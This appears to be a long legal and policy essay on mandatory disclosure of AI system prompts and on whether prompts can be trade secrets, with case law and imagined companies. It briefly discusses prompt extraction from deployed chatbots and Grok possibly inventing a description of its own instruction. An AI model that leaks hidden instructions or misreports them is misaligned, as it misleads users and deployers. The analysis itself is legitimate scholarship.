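The nearest parallel in subject matter to the February instruction is one that Anthropic published, which also concerned a political issue in which the chatbot's owner had a stake. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with U.S. export controls, and it restored access on July 1 after the government lifted the controls. The prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Willison quoted in August, told Claude to confirm that the suspension had happened, give a fair account of the controls without offering opinions, and refer users to Anthropic's own statement. Because the prompt is public,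 readers can judge whether Anthropic was being fair, and some may object that Claude recommends the company's own statement.

Most of what readers find is less important. In April 2026 Willison quoted an instruction in OpenAI's programming tool Codex that told the model never to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless clearly relevant.

### Why advocates want a law

The AI Futures Project recommends that companies publish their prompts and training specifications voluntarily, and that governments consider requiring it. It thinks a mandate would suit countries with large markets but no leading AI companies of their own, because anything a company published for one such market would be available worldwide. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to require the largest developers to publish a "system specification" that sets out a model's intended values, its policies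 on different kinds of content, and any later modifications that shape its answers. The specification would describe these rules but need not include the exact text of the prompt. The institute says the government should require companies to disclose these values but should not dictate them.

Supporters of a law argue first that few companies publish voluntarily. The America First Policy Institute adds that even the companies that publish their rules give too little detail for outsiders to check a model's behavior against them. It also cites an internal Meta document, leaked to Reuters by a whistleblower in August 2025, that permitted chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed those passages only after journalists asked about them. The company was free to keep the document secret and had little reason to change it until it leaked.

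xAI's record is a reason to doubt even the companies that do volunteer. It promised in May that the public could review every change, and in July it blamed text that the public had never seen. A legal duty could attach a penalty to such a gap. To be useful here, though, it would have to cover all the standing instructions that a company's software feeds to the model, because the July lines came from old code and not from the file that xAI was publishing. It would also have to make companies post changes automatically or very quickly, since each of the 2025 episodes was over within days.

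A company could still publish one prompt and use another. The AI Futures Project argues that regulators, investors and journalists punish an outright lie more harshly than silence, so most companies would comply, as most food companies report calories honestly. For the remaining cases, it wants laws that protect and reward whistleblowers. The argument is plausible for a large developer, where many employees would know about a second prompt, but weaker for a small deployer, where only the owner may know.

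The main objection to a mandate also concerns small companies. a16z's *AI Model Facts*, from a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, argues that disclosure rules and their penalties can burden small firms most. Posting an existing prompt takes little work, but a small firm would still have to work out what the law covered and risk a fine if it got this wrong. Limiting the duty to the largest developers, as the America First Policy Institute proposes, would meet this objection but would also exempt small deployers such as Brightwell.

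## Intermediate positions: partial, conditional and regulator-only disclosure

Brightwell's customers could learn about the trade-in instruction without the shop having to publish its prompt. A law could require a one-line notice in the chat window, or let an inspector read the prompt in confidence. Since 2025, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have mostly preferred such compromises to full secrecy or full publication, but few of the resulting rules mention system prompts.

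### Four design choices

A disclosure rule has to specify who sees the prompt, how much they see and when, and which products the rule covers.

Publication lets everyone check the prompt, including competitors and people looking for loopholes. A narrower rule might limit access to business customers, an auditor, or a regulator with a legal duty to keep the prompt confidential. The prompt then keeps most of its commercial value, because rivals cannot copy it. But confidential access protects the public only if someone reads the prompts and acts on them, so a regulator would need enough staff to review them.

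The amount disclosed can also vary. Brightwell could publish all three sentences of its prompt, or it could black out a detail, so that the public version read "If a customer's machine is more than [redacted] years old, mention our trade-in offer." It could also publish a summary, such as "This assistant promotes Brightwell's offers and does not recommend outside repairers." The summary would probably help shoppers most, but they would have to trust Brightwell to write it honestly. Redaction suits refund thresholds and customers' names, but it works badly if the company alone decides what to black out.

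A company could keep its current prompt public at all times, report each change within a set period, or hand over the text only after something goes wrong. The last option requires the least work. It would have covered Grok's "white genocide" replies if xAI had kept a copy of the instruction, but it might have missed the February instruction about Musk and Trump, which caused no obvious incident.

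Finally, a disclosure rule can be limited to the largest developers, to products with many users, or to fields such as medicine. Rules for the largest developers are the easiest to enforce but leave out shops like Brightwell.

The main rules and proposals combine these choices differently:

| Rule or bill | Status in December 2026 | Who sees the information | Does it reach the system prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
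| US guidance on federal AI purchases | In force | The purchasing agency | Only if the agency asks |
| RISE Act (US Senate bill) | Stalled | Everyone | Yes, for companies that want immunity |
| EU AI Act | In force | Regulators and companies that build on the model | Not by name |
| EU code of practice | In use, voluntary | The EU's AI Office | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Everyone | No |
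| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Everyone | No |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (US House bill) | Not enacted | Everyone, with some items for the regulator only | Not by name |

### What federal buyers may ask for

In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. Under the order, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents, so they can comply without disclosing the prompt.

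The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued that December, sets out what agencies must request for every language model they buy: the acceptable-use policy, a technical summary (a model, system or data card), resources for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies that need more assurance may also request other items, including "system-level prompts," particularly instructions on how to answer when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. The guidance suggests that chatbots for the public may justify these further requests.

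The second list also covers prompts that a reseller adds to another company's model. If a contractor sells an agency a benefits assistant built on Google's Gemini, for example, the agency could ask for the contractor's instructions as well as Google's. But the budget office concedes that a reseller may be unable to supply much unless the developer cooperates.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions in May. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, and it is not binding for national security systems. The legal site Lawfare criticized it for letting vendors evaluate their own performance and for exempting existing contracts. The second criticism is only partly fair, because agencies are supposed to amend those contracts where practicable, and before extending them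 at the latest.

A more serious weakness is that the agency reading a prompt has its own interest in the contents. Agencies must require compliance in new contracts, and a vendor that loses a contract for noncompliance can be charged the cost of removing its model. This gives vendors a reason to write prompts that suit the current administration. Because the agency receives the prompt in confidence, the public might not see the original instruction or the version written under pressure.

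### Immunity in exchange for publication

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act), which U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced on June 12, 2025, would give developers immunity from civil lawsuits over a product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used the product to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish a model card and a "model specification" before releasing the product and warn professionals about its known limitations. The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

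The bill defines the model specification to include the system prompt, any other text the product receives that users cannot see, any constitution that guides training, and the instructions given to human raters. This goes well beyond what Anthropic or xAI publishes. It would cover the unpublished blocks that Anthropic reportedly adds to Claude's prompt and the three old lines that xAI blamed for Grok's behavior in July 2025.

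"Developer" is equally broad and includes any company that sells an AI product under its own name, even if another company built the underlying model. OpenEvidence, whose product serves doctors, would be an obvious candidate for the bargain. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and it would have to justify each redaction in writing. Few lines of a medical prompt would qualify. An instruction on how to greet a doctor is unrelated to safety but is hardly a trade secret. An instruction on how to weigh a small clinical trial against a large one might be valuable, but it clearly affects safety.

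Under the bargain, a company such as OpenEvidence could keep its prompt secret and accept the legal risk if it valued secrecy more than protection from lawsuits. No official would have to judge what the prompt was worth. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, quotes the senator as saying that the bill "requires" developers to disclose model specifications, but the bill would require this only of developers that wanted the immunity.

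A company that rents its model could have trouble meeting the condition, because it could not publish text that the model's developer adds without telling it. The bill's update rule is also weak. A developer would have 30 days to revise its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure, and it would lose its immunity only if the delay caused the harm. A 30-day deadline would have been too slow for any of Grok's 2025 episodes, and a small edit to a prompt might not count as a new version.

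*Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, a page in the American Institute of Physics's tracker of science legislation, lists no cosponsors for the bill and no action since its introduction. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### Europe's regulator-only rule

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, have applied since August 2025. A developer must write technical documentation that regulators can request, and provide separate documentation to companies that build on its model. The required contents include the model's design, training and testing, but neither list names the system prompt. The only document every such developer must publish is a summary of its training data. Regulators must protect trade secrets in the confidential material they receive.

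In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. A company that signs this chapter agrees to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, including its system prompt, the principles it should follow, and the topics on which it should refuse. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company can remove sensitive commercial information.

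OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed all of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta refused to sign. OpenAI and Google have therefore agreed to show a regulator system prompts that they do not show their users. This appears to be the clearest regulator-only duty on system prompts now in operation.

But the code refers to "the" system prompt, as if each model had only one. A single OpenAI model may run with different instructions in ChatGPT, Codex and the API, and those instructions can change within days. A company has to submit its report by the time it puts the model on the market. After that, it has to update the report mainly if its case that the risks are acceptable no longer holds, so a new line promoting a product or a politician would probably not require an update. Brightwell would not have to report its prompt,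 because a shop that only writes instructions for a rented model does not count as the model's developer.

The Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the AI Office has read the prompts it received or objected to anything in them.

### California, New York and Congress

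Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that could kill many people. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a short report covering details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The signed version largely follows California's law and takes effect in January 2027.

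Neither law requires developers to disclose the text of their system prompts. A developer that uses a prompt as a safeguard against weapons misuse might mention it in its framework, but could describe the safeguard in general terms. Both laws also permit trade-secret redactions. In California, the company must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A similar duty to keep old prompts would cost little and would let investigators find out exactly what a chatbot's instructions had been on a given day.

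Federal legislation could displace both state laws. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would require similar public reports. According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, a summary from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the lawmakers behind the draft, these reports would have nearly the same contents as California's and also allow trade-secret redactions. The draft would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper judged in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that this could override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators' own draft would also override state AI laws.

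No bill introduced in 2026 appears to have named system prompts, although a minor state bill could easily have escaped notice. The closest is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), which Representative Don Beyer and two colleagues introduced in March. It would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) write the detailed rules, with some information going to the public and some only to the FTC. Companies would have to describe their efforts to align a model with a "model specification," including its intended behavior and guardrails. This requirement resembles the system specification that the America First Policy Institute proposed ten days earlier. A company could meet the bill's requirement with a general account that never quoted the prompt.

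If the FTC decided that its rules should cover prompts, a company could not redact a line merely as a trade secret, because the bill allows redactions only for security, public safety and compliance with federal law. The bill's thresholds, such as 10 million monthly users, also seem to apply to the model, including its use through other companies, so Brightwell could fall under the law because it rents a popular model. It would then have to link to the developer's disclosures and report any "significant change, retraining, or adaptation" of its own. The FTC would have to decide whether a three-sentence prompt counted as an adaptation.

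In September 2026, four senators from both parties proposed another transparency bill. According to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026), the bill would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, but it is unclear whether these would cover system prompts.

Most chatbot bills use "transparency" in a different sense. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills that year. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) uses "transparency" as the heading for provisions that would make companies tell users they are talking to a machine. Brightwell could comply with a small label reading "AI assistant" without telling its customers anything more about the trade-in offer. One Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (Illinois General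 Assembly, 2026), would make large chatbot providers publish a plan for public safety and child protection. Such a plan could describe what a company's prompts are supposed to achieve without reproducing them.

### The dispute over trade-secret exemptions

California's and New York's trade-secret exemptions would matter for prompts if a legislature copied them into a law requiring companies to publish prompts. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, examined the weakness these exemptions create in four state bills, two weeks before California's bill became law.

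Hattingh lists system prompts among the kinds of information that could qualify as trade secrets. The drafts let a developer redact whatever it considered necessary to protect its secrets, and the state had no procedure for challenging that decision. Courts often decide whether something is a trade secret only after a dispute, so until then a company has an incentive to claim protection for anything that might qualify. If a prompt law included the same exemption, Brightwell could black out all three sentences of its prompt, and the public would have to take its word that they were valuable.

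Hattingh proposes that a company should not be able to use trade secrecy to withhold information the public needs to understand catastrophic risks or how the company manages them. Companies would also submit their redactions, with reasons, to the state attorney general. If the attorney general objected, the company could argue its case and suggest another way to inform the public. Hattingh also warns that unqualified exemptions now could strengthen companies' constitutional objections to stricter rules later.

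The first change would do little to make system prompts public. Neither Brightwell's rule against outside repairers nor Grok's instruction to ignore certain sources concerns catastrophic risk, so companies could keep redacting both. Instructions on weapons and other dangerous subjects are the most likely to meet Hattingh's test. But he would still let companies redact information for public safety, and they could cite that reason for some of these instructions. A public-interest exception would have to be much broader to help ordinary users. It might, for example, cover any instruction that steers advice toward the company's interests.

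The second change would be more useful, because an official could reject a weak claim without waiting for a lawsuit. An attorney general could quickly conclude that Brightwell's prompt contained no real secret. But the procedure works better for a safety framework that changes once or twice a year than for prompts that thousands of companies may edit every week. An office that reviewed redactions only after a complaint could manage the volume, but users would first have to suspect that something was missing.

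Kilic (2024), a digital-rights scholar, argues in *Into Uncharted Waters* that trade secrets lack the defined limits and exceptions of other intellectual property, such as copyright, and that the law should add public-interest exceptions. She notes that the EU's trade-secrets directive already has exceptions for whistleblowing and for protecting certain legitimate interests. For system prompts, such exceptions could protect an employee who leaked an instruction to deceive customers, but they would not require the company to publish anything.

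Keller and Aplin's *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency* (2026) opposes carving areas of public interest out of trade-secret protection, arguing that such carve-outs are likely to be uncertain, over-inclusive and ineffective.

System prompts illustrate all three problems. Under a carve-out for information important to health, OpenEvidence could not be sure in advance which lines of its prompt had lost protection. A court that read the exception broadly might include the whole prompt, even instructions about tone and formatting that have no bearing on health. And because a carve-out removes only the company's legal protection, users would still not see the prompt if the company kept it on its servers and no law required publication.

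These objections count more against Kilic's proposal than against Hattingh's, which would limit redactions from documents that companies already have to publish. A duty to publish avoids the problem of ineffectiveness, but the uncertainty remains because a company would still have to guess what the public needed to know, and the attorney general might disagree.

Keller and Aplin would rely instead on third-party participation and new forms of public-interest stewardship. For system prompts, that might mean giving a consumer organization or a university ongoing confidential access to the full text and the right to publish its findings. Without releasing the prompt, it could report that Brightwell's assistant never recommends outside repairers. That would tell shoppers what they most need to know and give rivals almost nothing to copy. Unlike a regulator, such a body would not necessarily depend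 on the government of the day, although someone would have to choose and fund it.

For products as small as Brightwell's, this would cost more than publishing three sentences. It makes more sense where the prompt is valuable and bad advice is dangerous, as with OpenEvidence. It would also require continuous access, including to old versions. A university team that inspected Grok's prompt once a month in 2025 would probably have missed the May and July changes, because each affected replies for less than a day.

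## Whether a system prompt can be a trade secret

The trade-secret exemptions in the California and New York laws help a company only if it has a trade secret. No court appears to have decided whether a system prompt can be one. OpenEvidence's dispute with its rivals could have settled the question, but the company dropped its trade-secret claim after the defendants asked the court to dismiss it, according to the law firm Steptoe. The best guides are the statute, cases about ordinary software, and the few scholars and lawyers who have written about prompts.

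The main federal statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Its definition of a trade secret, in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers almost any kind of business or technical information that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. The information must also have actual or potential economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, splits the second condition in its model jury instruction, *Trade Secret—Defined*, so that jurors consider separately whether the information is secret and whether the secrecy gives it value.

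Two imaginary prompts show how the test works. Brightwell's has three sentences on the assistant's role, trade-ins and outside repairers. Carrow, which sells hospitals an assistant for pharmacists, has a 14-page prompt. It includes 30 sample questions with answers, which Carrow picked from several hundred by testing which ones reduced errors. It also has rules for ranking sources, such as preferring a national guideline to a single clinical trial unless the trial is newer and enrolled more than 1,000 patients.

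Both prompts are the kind of information that can be a trade secret. The Act's list includes methods, procedures, formulas and codes, and Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026) notes that prompts and prompt libraries may embody valuable know-how. OpenEvidence therefore did not need to call its prompt "code" to meet this part of the test, though the other parts are harder.

### Reasonable measures

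Inside a company, reasonable measures are mostly routine, such as limiting who can open the file, having those people sign confidentiality agreements, and recording who has read it. Carrow and Brightwell could both do all of this, though a shop that emailed its three-sentence prompt to a web designer and forgot about it would have a weak claim.

A company that uses another developer's model has another problem, because its software sends the prompt to that developer with every question. Whether this endangers the secret depends on the contract. Ropes & Gray argues that the same information can stay protected in a closed, contractually controlled environment but lose protection in an unrestricted public tool. In *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, a federal court dismissed a woman's trade-secret claims because she had voluntarily disclosed her frameworks to OpenAI while creating them with ChatGPT, according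 to IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026).

Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, pointed out in Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025) that ChatGPT's ordinary terms don't promise users confidentiality, but OpenAI's terms for businesses do. If a Carrow employee had worked out the ranking rules in a personal ChatGPT account, Carrow might have lost its trade secret claim to them before it had a product.

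The public can also get the prompt from the assistant itself. Hrdy thinks that information anyone can easily get out of an AI by simple prompting is "quite arguably not the subject of 'reasonable' secrecy precautions." But she adds that courts give great deference to precautions such as passwords and terms of use. Because the Act requires only reasonable measures, one leak would not necessarily defeat Carrow's claim.

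### Value that comes from secrecy

A prompt can be essential to a product and still have no value as a secret. Brightwell's assistant would not mention the trade-in offer without its prompt, but a rival shop would gain almost nothing by obtaining the text. Brightwell could reply that the Act also counts potential value, and that a competitor who knew its three-year threshold for trade-ins might offer them after two years. But the competitor could learn the threshold just as well from Brightwell's advertising.

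Carrow's prompt could save a rival months of testing, but Carrow would need its test results to prove this. Suppose its assistant gets 4 percent of a set of pharmacy questions wrong with the ranking rules and 9 percent wrong without them. That would be good evidence that the rules matter. Evidence that they also helped another company's model would be better, because a secret's value depends on what someone else could do with it.

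Hrdy asked in 2025 whether a system prompt matters enough to a model's performance for its secrecy to provide an economic advantage. The answer may change over time, because instructions that make up for a model's weaknesses lose their value when the next model doesn't have them. Carrow's sample answers may lose their value this way, but its ranking rules could stay valuable for longer because they depend on how much pharmacists should trust different kinds of evidence.

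### What rivals know or can easily find out

Information that is generally known or readily ascertainable also cannot be a trade secret. In 2016, Congress changed the test from what "the public" knows or can readily ascertain to what other people who could profit from the information know or can readily ascertain. A rule that every developer of medical software already uses is therefore not a secret, even if no pharmacist knows it.

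Brightwell's first sentence follows a formula familiar to anyone who has written a prompt. The other two show up in the assistant's behavior, since a customer with an old machine sees the trade-in offer but never a repairer's name. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, dealt with visible features of this kind in *IDX Systems Corporation v. Epic Systems Corporation* (2002), a dispute over billing software for doctors. It held that "things that any user or passer-by sees at a glance," such as the look of a data-entry screen, are readily ascertainable.

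Limiting a product to paying customers does not make its obvious functions secret. In the Seventh Circuit's *NEXT Payment Solutions, Inc. v. CLEAResult Consulting, Inc.* (2026), a software company argued that its features were secret because they were on the internal side of an appointment-booking tool, which the public could not open. The court held that functions obvious to any user were not secret, whoever the users were, even though the client's staff had signed nondisclosure agreements.

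Pharmacists who use Carrow's assistant would soon notice that it tends to cite national guidelines. They would be much less likely to notice the 1,000-patient threshold, and they could not tell from the answers which 30 examples the assistant had been given. A rival could try to work out the threshold by asking hundreds of carefully varied questions, but information that takes that much effort to find is arguably not *readily* ascertainable. The assistant's behavior alone therefore reveals its general approach but not the details a competitor would want.

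### The European test

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) requires that a trade secret be secret, that it have commercial value because it is secret, and that the person lawfully in control of it have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, notes that this wording follows the World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement. The American and European tests are therefore similar, and Brightwell's prompt would probably fail both.

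The directive differs in some ways that matter for prompts. It does not list kinds of information. It measures secrecy against people "within the circles that normally deal with" such information, which for Carrow would mean developers of medical AI. It also explicitly allows a combination to be secret even if its components are not, which would help Carrow because other developers probably use many of its individual rules.

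Another difference could hurt Carrow. Under the American definition, information loses protection if others can readily find it out "through proper means," so an owner can argue that a method was improper even if it was quick. The European definition excludes information that is "readily accessible" and does not mention means. Read literally, it could deny protection to a prompt that any user could obtain in a minute, even by improper means. A European court might still read the American qualification into the directive, because otherwise weak security would excuse improper methods of obtaining a secret.

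### Why "our system prompt" may not be enough

A company that sues over a trade secret must also identify the secret. NEXT, the booking-software company, gave the court a spreadsheet of 34 software "modules" and five combinations of them. It described one module's secret process as one that "manages the inventory of appointments." The Seventh Circuit ruled that NEXT had described only what its software did, not how.

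A company could avoid that mistake by giving the court its whole prompt under seal, but it might still have to identify which parts are secret. In the 2002 case, IDX offered a 43-page description of its software and then the complete documentation. The Seventh Circuit found both inadequate because neither separated the secrets from the ordinary material that goes into any software package. Carrow's 14 pages would also contain ordinary material, such as an instruction to be polite and a placeholder for the date. The court acknowledged that a precise claim tips off rivals to where the secrets are, but said judges can reduce the risk with protective orders, which limit who may see the evidence.

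Carrow would do better to list the ranking rules and the 30 examples and explain which parts other developers do not know. Brightwell would have nothing to put on such a list. Carrow could also claim the combination as a trade secret. The Seventh Circuit left this possibility open in 2026, citing a 1990 case in which a company won protection for a package of generic programs. Each program was publicly known, but an expert testified that competitors could not readily duplicate the way they fitted together.

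However, the Ninth Circuit held in August 2025, in *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech*, that the federal Act does not require a plaintiff to identify its secrets with particularity when it first sues. The trial judge had struck out nine of the eleven secrets claimed by Quintara, a DNA-sequencing company, before the two sides had exchanged evidence. The appeals court reversed, saying that whether a secret is specific enough is usually a question for summary judgment (a ruling on the evidence without a trial) or for trial.

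D'Amore (2025), in *Quintara Clarifies — and Complicates — Trade Secret Identification Under the DTSA*, agreed with the reversal but objected to making specificity a question of fact for a jury, because the Act's definition of a trade secret doesn't mention specificity. He sees identifying the secret as a way for the judge to manage the case, and thinks the plaintiff should have a fixed and precise list by the time experts give evidence. Under either approach, a plaintiff who describes the secret only as "our system prompt" might be able to begin a lawsuit but is unlikely to win it.

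AI companies have already run into this problem. OpenEvidence's opponents argued that it had not identified a trade secret in its "system prompt," Steptoe reported. OpenEvidence's complaint also claimed trade secrets in its methods for weighting and organizing sources. Those sound more like Carrow's rules, but under the Seventh Circuit's approach the company would still have had to say how the weighting worked. In *X.AI LLC v. Bonta*, a 2026 challenge to California's law on disclosing training data, a federal court refused to block the law while the case continued. The court found xAI's description of its secret datasets too "generalized" and "abstract," according to EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce.

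This requirement also weakens the case for keeping whole prompts secret, because a company that can identify its secrets for a judge could also redact them and publish the rest.

### The comparison with source code

Programmers write software as source code, which other programmers can read. A compiler then turns it into object code, machine instructions that people find very hard to follow. Companies typically sell only the object code, so millions of people can own a program without learning how its authors wrote it. The Seventh Circuit quoted another appeals court's general rule that source code is not readily ascertainable and therefore qualifies for trade secret protection.

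Hrdy (2025), in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, expected courts to apply these software precedents to AI. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, agreed that a system prompt resembles source code in some ways, since both specify how a product behaves and are meant to stay hidden from users.

The comparison with compiled software fails because nobody compiles a prompt. The model's software splits it into tokens that can be converted directly back into the original words. The model works from the full text and can repeat it in an answer. Gershenson and Pope, lawyers in private practice, add that developers design language models to give complete and helpful responses, which makes a prompt harder to keep secret. They think a court could well find a prompt readily ascertainable if someone with legitimate credentials gets it just by asking. In a 2025 column, the law firm Troutman Pepper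 Locke similarly asked whether details that a model freely provides can still qualify as a trade secret.

In one respect, though, a prompt is safer than compiled software. A buyer of compiled software has the whole program on his own computer and can study it. A user of Carrow's assistant never receives the prompt itself, only the model's description of it, which may be incomplete or invented, as Grok's description of its "white genocide" instruction may have been. This protection is limited, because a rival does not need an exact copy. If the model described the 1,000-patient rule roughly correctly, the rival could test the rule and use it.

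Gershenson and Pope's example of Coca-Cola shows how much "readily" matters. In early 2026 a YouTuber announced a "chemically identical" version after a year of work with borrowed laboratory equipment. A formula that takes a year and a mass spectrometer to copy is much harder to get than a paragraph that a chatbot will recite. But a prompt that a chatbot almost never recites may be more like the Coca-Cola formula. The source-code comparison therefore fits some products better than others, and a court would need evidence of how reliably a particular assistant withholds its instructions.

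Companies can make the comparison fit better. Steptoe recommends keeping sensitive logic out of components that are directly exposed when a model answers. Carrow could move its ranking rules into an ordinary program that sorts the sources before the model sees them, and the rules would then be source code in the usual sense. The sample answers would have to stay in the prompt because the model learns by reading them.

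### Hrdy's argument about selling a secret

Hrdy's article "Keeping ChatGPT a Trade Secret While Selling It Too," in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, examines how a company can claim secrecy for a technology it offers to everyone. According to a summary by the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law, she argues that companies such as OpenAI will rely on both trade-secret law and contracts. Their terms of use forbid customers to reverse engineer the product, or study it to work out how it was made, and may also forbid building a competing one.

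Some software cases suggest that breaking such terms could count as trade-secret misappropriation as well as breach of contract. The difference matters because a trade-secret claim, unlike a contract claim, can reach people who never agreed to the terms but later use the information, and the remedies can be harsher. Hrdy counters that the federal Act expressly permits reverse engineering and therefore overrides any state law that would treat it as misappropriation just because a standard-form contract prohibited it.

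If she is right, a company cannot turn an easily discovered prompt into a trade secret by adding a line to its terms of use. Hrdy made a related point about OpenEvidence, whose terms told users that the software contained confidential information. She doubted courts would find that an unnegotiated mass-market contract bound users to confidentiality. Even so, she expected OpenEvidence's case to look very strong at first because of how the defendant had allegedly obtained access. In October 2025, she answered "Potentially" to the question of whether system prompts can be trade secrets.

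Carrow has an advantage because it sells to hospitals and can negotiate each contract. In the IDX case, the Seventh Circuit threw out the trade-secret claim but let IDX pursue a claim that its customer had broken a negotiated promise not to disclose how the software worked. The judges saw such promises as a way to protect valuable information that might not qualify as a trade secret. Such promises would not help Brightwell, because its shoppers sign nothing.

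### Why copyright is a weak substitute

Copyright protects the wording of a text and does not require secrecy, so a company might hope to use it where trade-secret law fails. In November 2025 the Huangpu District People's Court in Shanghai ruled on whether prompts qualify for copyright. The city's higher court said the question had no precedent, according to City News Service's *Shanghai Court Issues Landmark AI Prompt Copyright Ruling*.

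The plaintiff had written six prompts for the image generator Midjourney to produce pictures of jellyfish, butterflies and other subjects in the style of the Art Nouveau painter Alphonse Mucha, drawn as if on papyrus. The plaintiff then found nearly identical images on the defendants' social media account and identical prompts under another Midjourney account. These were user prompts, and Midjourney had made them public, so the plaintiff could not keep them secret.

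The court dismissed the claim. *Copyright in AI Prompts* (Sookman, 2026) includes long translated extracts from the decision. The judges found that the prompts lacked originality because they listed conventional artistic terms without grammatical or logical connections. They also held that the prompts expressed an idea of what to draw, and copyright does not protect ideas. The court worried that protecting short lists of keywords would restrict how others use ordinary language. *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (China IP Law Update, 2026) reports that the plaintiff also failed to prove that the defendants controlled the second Midjourney account.

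The ruling has limited weight as precedent, even in China. The court also accepted that a prompt with distinctive literary expression might qualify. Sookman questioned whether the judges had appreciated how much each keyword conveyed to Midjourney. Carrow's prompt, with its full sentences and 30 written answers, would have a much better claim to originality than a list of art terms.

But Carrow would gain little from winning. Copyright would stop a competitor from copying Carrow's sentences, but not from stating the 1,000-patient rule in different words. American copyright law might not protect the instructions at all. Sookman points to a 1995 case in which an appeals court denied copyright in the menu commands of the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 because people used them to operate the program. Courts could view a prompt the same way.

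The Korean lawyer 정 (2026), in *공들인 프롬프트, 회사 권리가 될 수 있는가*, concluded that companies should protect their prompts mainly through trade secrecy and contracts, since most business prompts are lists of keywords and conditions. He warned that a prompt stops being secret as soon as the company publishes it. Copyright would survive publication, so if a law made Carrow publish its prompt, a competitor might still be unable to paste all 14 pages into its own product. But it could read them, learn the rules and write its own version.

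## Whether extracting a prompt is lawful reverse engineering

Suppose Carrow, the imaginary company with the pharmacists' assistant, persuaded a court that its ranking rules were a trade secret. Trade-secret law would forbid a competitor from getting them by improper means, such as theft or bribery, but would permit reverse engineering. Prompt extraction (getting a deployed model to reveal its system prompt through ordinary use of the product) is hard to classify because the user types into the same box as every other customer but wants text that the company tried to hide.

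OpenEvidence sued three competitors in 2025 for allegedly trying to extract its prompts, but all three cases ended before a court decided whether extracting a prompt is lawful reverse engineering. The closest precedents involve radiation detectors, boat hulls, a chemical plant and life insurance quotes.

### Why the law permits reverse engineering

The U.S. Supreme Court explained the rule in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974). A division of Kewanee had spent more than $1 million learning to grow large synthetic crystals that detect radiation. Several employees who had signed confidentiality agreements left for Bicron, a new competitor, which grew a crystal of the same size in less than a year. Bicron argued that Ohio's trade-secret law conflicted with federal patent law.

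The Court disagreed, partly because a trade secret gives its owner much less protection than a patent does. A patent stops everyone else from using an invention for a fixed period in return for its publication, while a trade secret stops only people who get or use it wrongfully. Anyone else may invent the same thing independently, or start with the finished product and work backward to the process. If the law banned working backward, an owner could have something close to a patent that never expired, without publishing anything or showing that the invention was new.

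Florida once banned a form of reverse engineering in which boatbuilders made a mold directly from a competitor's hull and sold the copies. In *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the statute because the hull was on public sale without a patent, and a state could not take away the public's right to study and copy it.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 excludes reverse engineering, independent derivation and "any other lawful means of acquisition" from its definition of improper means. The definition includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breaching a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to breach it, and espionage "through electronic or other means."

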